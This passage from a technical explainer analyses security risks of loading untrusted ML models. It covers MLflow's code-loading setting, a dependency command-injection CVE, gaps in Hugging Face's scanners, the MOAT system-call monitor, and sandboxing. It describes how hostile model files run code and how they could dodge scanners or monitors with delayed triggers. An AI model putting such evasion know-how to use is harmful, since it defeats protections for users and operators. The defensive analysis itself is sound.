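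| a Transformers model with a custom architecture or component | loading it runs the saved code |
| a LlamaIndex model whose settings name certain objects | MLflow imports and builds the classes that the settings name |

This list is much better than the old setting because it is based on what can run rather than on one file format. The last row covers the problem that Hydra's users had, and the fifth covers models with no declared code folder, a case that a reviewer could easily miss. The setting is an environment variable, so it applies to a whole program, including loading calls made by other libraries. In Transformers and vLLM, such calls sometimes ignored the user's refusal.

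The first row describes the most disruptive restriction. Every PyFunc model names a loader, even if it is MLflow's own module for scikit-learn, so MLflow blocks harmless models too. Users can get around this by calling the flavor's own function, such as `mlflow.pytorch.load_model()`, which doesn't take a module name from the file. But MLflow's standard serving command uses PyFunc, as does its tool for running models on Spark. A company that serves models with the standard command therefore can't turn code off, although a researcher examining a stranger's model can.

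A more selective rule could accept PyFunc models whose `loader_module` belongs to MLflow and which have no code folder. Both conditions would be necessary. If MLflow checked only the module's name, an attacker could name MLflow's scikit-learn loader and put a file in `code/` with the same name as a library that the loader imports. Python looks in that folder first, so it could import the attacker's file instead. The rule would also depend on each of MLflow's own loaders being safe, and the omissions in the statsmodels, DSPy and SHAP loaders are a reason for caution. The new setting avoids that dependence for PyFunc calls by refusing them all.

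A format may need an extra check even if its description doesn't mention pickle. MLflow can save a PyTorch model as a `.pt2` file, which stores a traced graph, but PyTorch's function for loading these files reads parts of them with unrestricted pickle. When model code is off, MLflow first tests every record in the file with PyTorch's restricted reader and refuses to load the model if any record fails. MLflow requires PyTorch 2.10 or later for this check because older versions of the restricted reader have known vulnerabilities.

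The setting still allows model code by default, which MLflow's maintainers attribute to backward compatibility. A strict default would block every PyFunc model and so break many working systems. But users may not know the setting exists, because MLflow's announcement of version 3.18.0 leaves it out of the highlights. According to the same announcement, MLflow can now run users' custom scoring code in containers with no network access, read-only system files and limits on memory and time. The maintainers evidently consider some user-supplied Python dangerous enough to isolate, but MLflow doesn't isolate the Python inside a model by default.

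### Code that runs before loading

A package can also run code while someone installs its dependencies. `load_model` doesn't install anything, so the necessary libraries must already be installed. But when a user serves a model, MLflow automatically installs the packages listed in the model's files.

CVE-2025-15379 was a mistake in that step. NVD's *CVE-2025-15379 Detail* (2026) explains that MLflow inserted the dependencies from `python_env.yaml` directly into a shell command. A shell treats some characters as instructions, for example to end one command and start another, so an attacker could put a command where a package name should have been. The flaw affected operators who deployed a model in a container with `env_manager=LOCAL`. The command ran while the container was being prepared, so a check on the loading call would have come too late.

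The sources give three different version ranges:

- NVD lists 3.8.0 as affected and 3.8.2 as the fix.
- OSV's *GHSA-r23q-823p-vmf7* (2026) gives 3.8.1 as the fix. Its description mentions only 3.8.0, but its table includes every earlier version back to 0.0.1, apparently because nobody recorded when the mistake first appeared.
- Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command ('Command Injection')* lists everything before 3.9.0rc0, a test release of version 3.9.0.

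Version 3.9.0 or later is safe according to all three accounts. For older versions, MITRE's *CVE-2025-15379* (2026) includes a workaround from Red Hat, which recommends avoiding `env_manager=LOCAL` or using it only with model files from trusted sources. OSV scores the flaw 10 out of 10, assuming that an attack requires no action by the victim. That somewhat overstates the risk, because an operator has to deploy the attacker's model with one particular setting.

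Installation is still unsafe after the shell command is fixed, because the model's author chooses which packages the server installs, and one of them could be malicious. If pip, Python's standard installer, downloads a package as source code, it may run the package's build script during installation. With a *wheel*, a ready-built package, pip mostly just unpacks the files, and the code runs when a program imports them. The attacker's code can run either way unless the operator checks the list of packages first.

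MLflow can record the exact version of every dependency, including indirect ones. Like pinning a repository's revision, this protects against later changes but not against a package that was malicious from the start.

An author can also put wheels inside the model. MLflow's documentation suggests this for private libraries during development, but recommends a private package server or cloud storage in production. MLflow also has a function that packs all of a model's dependencies this way. *Use custom Python libraries with Model Serving*, a guide from Databricks, the company that created MLflow, says the model then uses exactly the same libraries as in the training environment. This is sensible within one company, because it avoids surprises and the server no longer depends on a public package index. But anyone who loads a stranger's model packed this way runs the stranger's copies of familiar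 libraries. A wheel with NumPy's name and version number could contain altered code, and a reviewer who read only the package list would not notice.

### Trusting the store

In Databricks Runtime and Databricks Model Serving, MLflow skips most of the checks and loads PyFunc models, pickled models and bundled code even if an administrator has set the new option to false. The reason given in MLflow's documentation is that Databricks keeps models in a managed store that protects them from unauthorised changes.

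This is a reasonable answer to tampering. If a company's own staff trained a model and nobody else can alter it, refusing its code would achieve little. But an employee who is allowed to upload models could download a malicious one from a public hub and save it in the store, which would then protect the malicious version from changes. The setting would be most useful in that situation.

Outside Databricks, organisations have to protect their own model stores, and MLflow's server has had security flaws. Red Hat's *Bug 2481117 (CVE-2026-2651)* (2026) records one from May 2026, in which unauthorised access to multipart uploads, a way of sending large files in pieces, could lead to arbitrary code execution. PyFunc makes such flaws more serious because someone who can replace a stored model can run code on every machine that later loads it, even if the people loading it had good reason to trust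 the model they chose.

Apache's Spark guidance recommends validating a model's cryptographic hash. A team could record the hash of the whole folder when it reviews a model, then compare it before each load. The team has to keep the hash somewhere an attacker can't write, unlike the one in ONNX's download function. The hash also has to cover `MLmodel`, the environment files and everything in `code/`, because an attacker can change what runs without changing the weights.

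## Do scanning and isolation work when the loader fails?

A hash can show that a model hasn't changed since someone reviewed it, but few people review a model they have just downloaded. If the loader fails to block hostile code, a scanner may still detect it, either by inspecting the file or by watching what the model does, and a sandbox may limit what the code can reach.

### What a scanner can find in a file

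*Static scanning* means inspecting a file without running it. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file in a repository at each commit. Static scanning is fast and carries little risk, because any hostile code never runs, but some formats are much easier to inspect than others.

Scanning rules can cover the `config.json` in a Keras archive as well as the operator names in a TensorFlow graph. JFrog's *Keras model with Custom Layers calling malicious functions* recommends unpacking the archive, finding each Lambda layer that refers to a function, and looking for well-known dangerous function names. This is a blocklist, so it would have missed Keras's own download function until someone added it to the list.

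Detecting stored bytecode in a Lambda layer is easier than determining whether it is malicious, and scanners handle it differently. A rule in Protect AI's Guardian scanner reports Lambda layers even when it finds no malicious code in them, according to Palo Alto Networks, which now publishes Guardian's rules. JFrog's scanner instead analyses the code for malicious use, which Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes as a way to reduce false alarms.

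Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, the documentation for an open-source scanner, describes rules that check for custom operators and path traversal in ONNX files, and for template-injection patterns in chat templates. A template that only adds an English instruction to the prompt would contain no such pattern.

### Eleven files on Hugging Face

Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners on Hugging Face in 2025, several weeks after the Keras and Skops flaws they had found became public. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded an exploit for each of the six flaws and five more Keras models for comparison. The exploits opened a command shell, and the researchers did not disguise them.

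| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras file that names a Python function (CVE-2025-1550) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras file that turns safe mode off (CVE-2025-9906) | Suspicious | stuck in a queue | none |
| HDF5 file with a hostile Lambda layer (CVE-2025-9905) | no result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| two Skops files (CVE-2025-54412 and CVE-2025-54413) | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
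| pickle file with a `.skops` extension (CVE-2025-54886) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras` file with a hostile Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| two Keras files with a harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| two Keras files with no Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Two other scanners also missed the problem. ClamAV, a general malware scanner, reported no issue with any file. Picklescan, which looks for dangerous pickle data, labelled every file "not a pickle", although one was. When the researchers uploaded that pickle under other names, Picklescan recognised it with a `.pkl` or `.h5` extension but not with `.skops`, `.keras` or `.json`. Skops had chosen its loader by content, so it treated the file as a pickle when Picklescan did not.

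Protect AI caught CVE-2025-1550 because it had added a rule for such files after the flaw became public. According to Palo Alto Networks, the rule compares a model's layers with the standard Keras names and reports any that don't match. It therefore also flags legitimate models with custom layers. Palo Alto Networks' *google / gemma-2-9b-keras* shows that a scan in February 2026 marked Google's own Gemma 2 model "Unsafe" under this rule, and its *keras / qwen2.5_math_instruct_7b_en* shows the same result for a model from the Keras account. Both listings give the custom layer as the only reason.

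The test was too small to estimate how often scanners fail in general. But the task was easy, since the exploits were undisguised and targeted published flaws, and the scanners still missed two of the six completely.

### "Safe" can mean "not supported"

Hugging Face's final label is the most severe result from any scanner. This helps when scanners differ in what they can detect, as with CVE-2025-1550, where one scanner caught what the other missed. But it also means one scanner's false alarm is enough to label a harmless Lambda layer "Unsafe".

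The label is most misleading when no scanner understands the format. None of the scanners supported Skops, but the results "No issue" and "Not a model" both counted as no warning, so the hostile files were labeled "Safe". Users couldn't distinguish them from files that several scanners had examined. This reassurance probably affects whether people load a model, since 39 of the 53 practitioners in the researchers' survey said they would be more comfortable loading one from a hub with scanners.

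A missing badge is also ambiguous, since Hugging Face says a file without one may be waiting for a scan, being scanned, or affected by a scanning error. The Keras exploit that stayed in JFrog's queue therefore looked much like a new upload.

In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) measured how often scanners fail to reach a verdict. They built 135 groups of pickle and PyTorch files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only 67 groups (49.6%). Of the 68 groups without a verdict, 48 were malicious. Promptfoo's ModelAudit gave a verdict on every group and caught all the malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless groups. The files were synthetic, and many of the harmless ones used custom objects that a strict scanner might reasonably flag. Still, a scanner's accuracy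 means little unless its makers also report how many files got no verdict.

Hugging Face could fix the label without improving any scanner. It could show "not checked" when no scanner supports a format, and otherwise list the scanners that completed their analysis.

### More scanners, similar gaps

Hugging Face has added scanners since the test. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that the Hub would display VirusTotal's scan results. It also said it was adding support for Picklescan, ModelScan and another pickle tool to its own service. Cisco has updated ClamAV, the scanner it develops, to look for threats specific to AI models.

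Even so, the gap for Skops may remain. In *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, Chhabria compared four open-source scanners in March 2026 and found that only ModelAudit covered Skops, ONNX and GGUF. ModelAudit has rules for all three Skops flaws, but users have to run it separately. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* does not list Skops or ONNX as supported formats. That list may be incomplete, because it also omits `.keras` files, which JFrog says elsewhere that it analyses.

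Chhabria, who works for Promptfoo and so has an interest in the comparison, also describes a TensorFlow Lite file on the Hub that contained operators for reading and writing files. VirusTotal, JFrog and ClamAV all reported no issue, while Picklescan and ModelScan didn't support the format. Scanners have also missed less obvious TensorFlow operators. The scanners that Siddiq and colleagues ran on reachable repository code mostly weren't designed for Python source.

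### Watching what a model does

After their scanner test, Digregorio and colleagues suggested that hubs also observe how models behave. In June 2026 they published MOAT, which does this by monitoring *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network.

Ordinary programs do such different things that it is hard to define normal behaviour for all of them. Models are more alike, because thousands of them run through the same library code. A Keras model that loads from a local file, for instance, has no reason to contact a server. Digregorio and colleagues therefore wrote an allowlist for each combination of library and phase. Their working version for Linux, RE-MOAT, applies it as follows:

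1. It loads the libraries and prepares the hardware first, so that their normal start-up activity doesn't count against the model.
2. It starts one phase, such as loading, and intercepts each system call until the phase ends.
3. It translates the call into an action, taking details such as the file's path into account. One type of call, for example, can create either a thread inside the program or a separate process.
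4. It compares the action with the allowlist and logs anything that isn't there.

To build the allowlists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They examined each new action by hand to make sure allowing it wouldn't help an attacker. The lists have only 4 to 21 entries each. They estimate that an experienced analyst could add another library in one or two working days.

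This method doesn't depend on knowing how an attack works. Code that steals a private key has to open the key's file, whether the code came from a Lambda layer, a pickle or a TensorFlow operator.

### How strong the evidence is

The researchers ran three tests:

| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| exploits for known and new flaws | 31 | detected all 31 |
| public models from Hugging Face | 77,974 | flagged 23, all malicious |
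| a dataset from earlier research | 334 | no misses and no false alarms |

The 31 exploits included the four TensorFlow attacks by Zhu and colleagues, 23 based on eight published CVEs, and four based on the `TFSMLayer` flaw in Keras, which wasn't yet public. The researchers had noticed that flaw when their tool showed harmless Keras models loading outside files. They finished the allowlists before testing any exploits, so the result is good evidence that the method can detect unfamiliar attacks. But the exploits are less varied than you might expect from a set of 31, because they were all built for versions of the same four goals: running code, leaking a file, revealing the victim's network address and gaining remote access.

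For the Hugging Face test, the researchers manually checked only the 23 models that the tool had flagged, so the test shows that false alarms are rare, but not how many hostile models the tool missed. The test covered only the loading of PyTorch and Keras files, so it couldn't have revealed an attack that runs only during inference. The researchers also excluded 10,815 files that needed additional libraries. A hub that adopted the tool would have to mark such files as unchecked, or attackers could avoid analysis by requiring an unusual library.

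The result on the 334 earlier models depends on what counts as malicious. The researchers relabelled 21 of them as harmless, 18 of which only printed a message or did something similar. Under the original labels, 80 models were malicious and RE-MOAT missed those 21, or 26%. The new labels are reasonable for a tool meant to detect damage to the computer. Under the new labels, ModelScan missed five malicious models and wrongly flagged 35 harmless ones. All the models in this dataset used pickle, so these results are weak evidence of how the two tools would compare on other formats.

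MOAT's design also covers training, but the researchers evaluated only loading and inference, and for TensorFlow they evaluated only inference. They didn't test Python files from a repository, ONNX models or chat templates. A template that secretly changes the prompt would be particularly hard to catch this way, because it needs no unusual system calls.

### Cost, triggers and evasion

On a laptop CPU, RE-MOAT took between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds to set up, and tracing added at most about 3.2 seconds. Larger models take longer to trace during loading because the program makes more system calls to read them. Model size affects tracing time much less during inference, since matrix arithmetic doesn't involve system calls. These delays are small enough for a hub to check each upload or for a user to check a model before adopting it.

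A hostile model could behave normally during the check. It might look for signs of monitoring, or wait for a certain date or an unusual input before acting maliciously. RE-MOAT has no countermeasures against this, and the researchers don't claim it would withstand an attacker trying to evade it. They know of no public model that tries to evade detection, though the virtual-machine checks that Siddiq and colleagues found in repository code could be used to do so.

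Monitoring a model throughout its use would expose an attack that waits. RE-MOAT would slow the model down because it interrupts the program at every system call. For continuous use, the researchers suggest eBPF, a Linux feature that can run the checks inside the operating system. The monitor would also have to block forbidden actions. RE-MOAT only logs them, which helps investigators after a private key is stolen but doesn't prevent the theft.

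Some companies already combine the two kinds of scanning. Cisco describes a system called Cerberus that receives notices when repositories on Hugging Face change and checks them with methods that include file inspection and sandboxing.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Isolation doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. The most common tool is a *container*, which gives a program its own files and processes but shares the host's *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel may let hostile code escape. gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel.

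OpenAI faced a similar problem when it needed to run code written by a language model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that OpenAI chose gVisor because an ordinary container can share resources with its host. OpenAI also used firewall rules to block all network connections except those needed to control the experiment. The same setup would also suit loading an untrusted model.

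*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports how much gVisor slowed AI agents in a healthcare deployment. It added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, which hardly mattered because the language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. It also made reading files in sequence 20% to 40% slower. That didn't affect these agents, which used models on a remote service, but loading a large local model consists mostly of reading files. If the reading normally takes a minute, the same slowdown would add 12 to 24 seconds, which would matter little for a server that loads its model once a day.

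Choosing a container or virtual machine is only part of the work, because hostile code can still use whatever the operator puts inside. These measures address different paths:

| Measure | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| a container holding only the model's files | ONNX paths and TensorFlow operators that reach the user's private files | kernel flaws |
| gVisor or a virtual machine | most escapes through the host's kernel | flaws in the sandbox, and leaks through shared hardware |
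| no network access | downloads by Keras models, code from a second repository, and direct transmission of secrets | secrets hidden in the model's answers |
| read-only files | changes to startup scripts, SSH keys and installed packages | code that runs only in memory |
| no credentials | theft of access tokens and private keys | theft of the data the model receives |
| limits on time and memory | endless chat templates and oversized ONNX arrays | false or manipulated answers |

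Leaks through shared hardware are a smaller concern for most users, but they do occur. In *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024), a classifier used to attack gVisor containers reached 71.2% accuracy.

To work within the network restriction, users can download the model and any packages without importing them, then start the sandbox offline. Users need a separate sandbox, with access only to the package server, to install the packages. A prediction server has to accept requests, but its operator can still block connections that the model tries to open.

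The isolation must last for as long as the model runs. A user who loads a model once in a sandbox and then moves it to an ordinary computer has only run a short behavioural test.

Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, relies mainly on the isolation of its cloud notebooks, according to Digregorio and colleagues. A hostile model running in a notebook can't directly reach files on the user's laptop, but it can reach the data the user has put there in the notebook. The protection also ends when the user downloads the model and runs it elsewhere.

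No sandbox protects the data a model processes from the model itself. A hostile model that reads medical scans could alter a diagnosis, or encode details from one patient's scan in its answer to another request. An operator can limit such leaks by running a separate copy of the model for each customer and deleting it afterwards. Altered answers are harder to prevent, and they matter most when the model is an agent. In the mock-shop experiment by Fogel and colleagues, a sandbox that allowed the purchase could also have allowed the theft of the card details.
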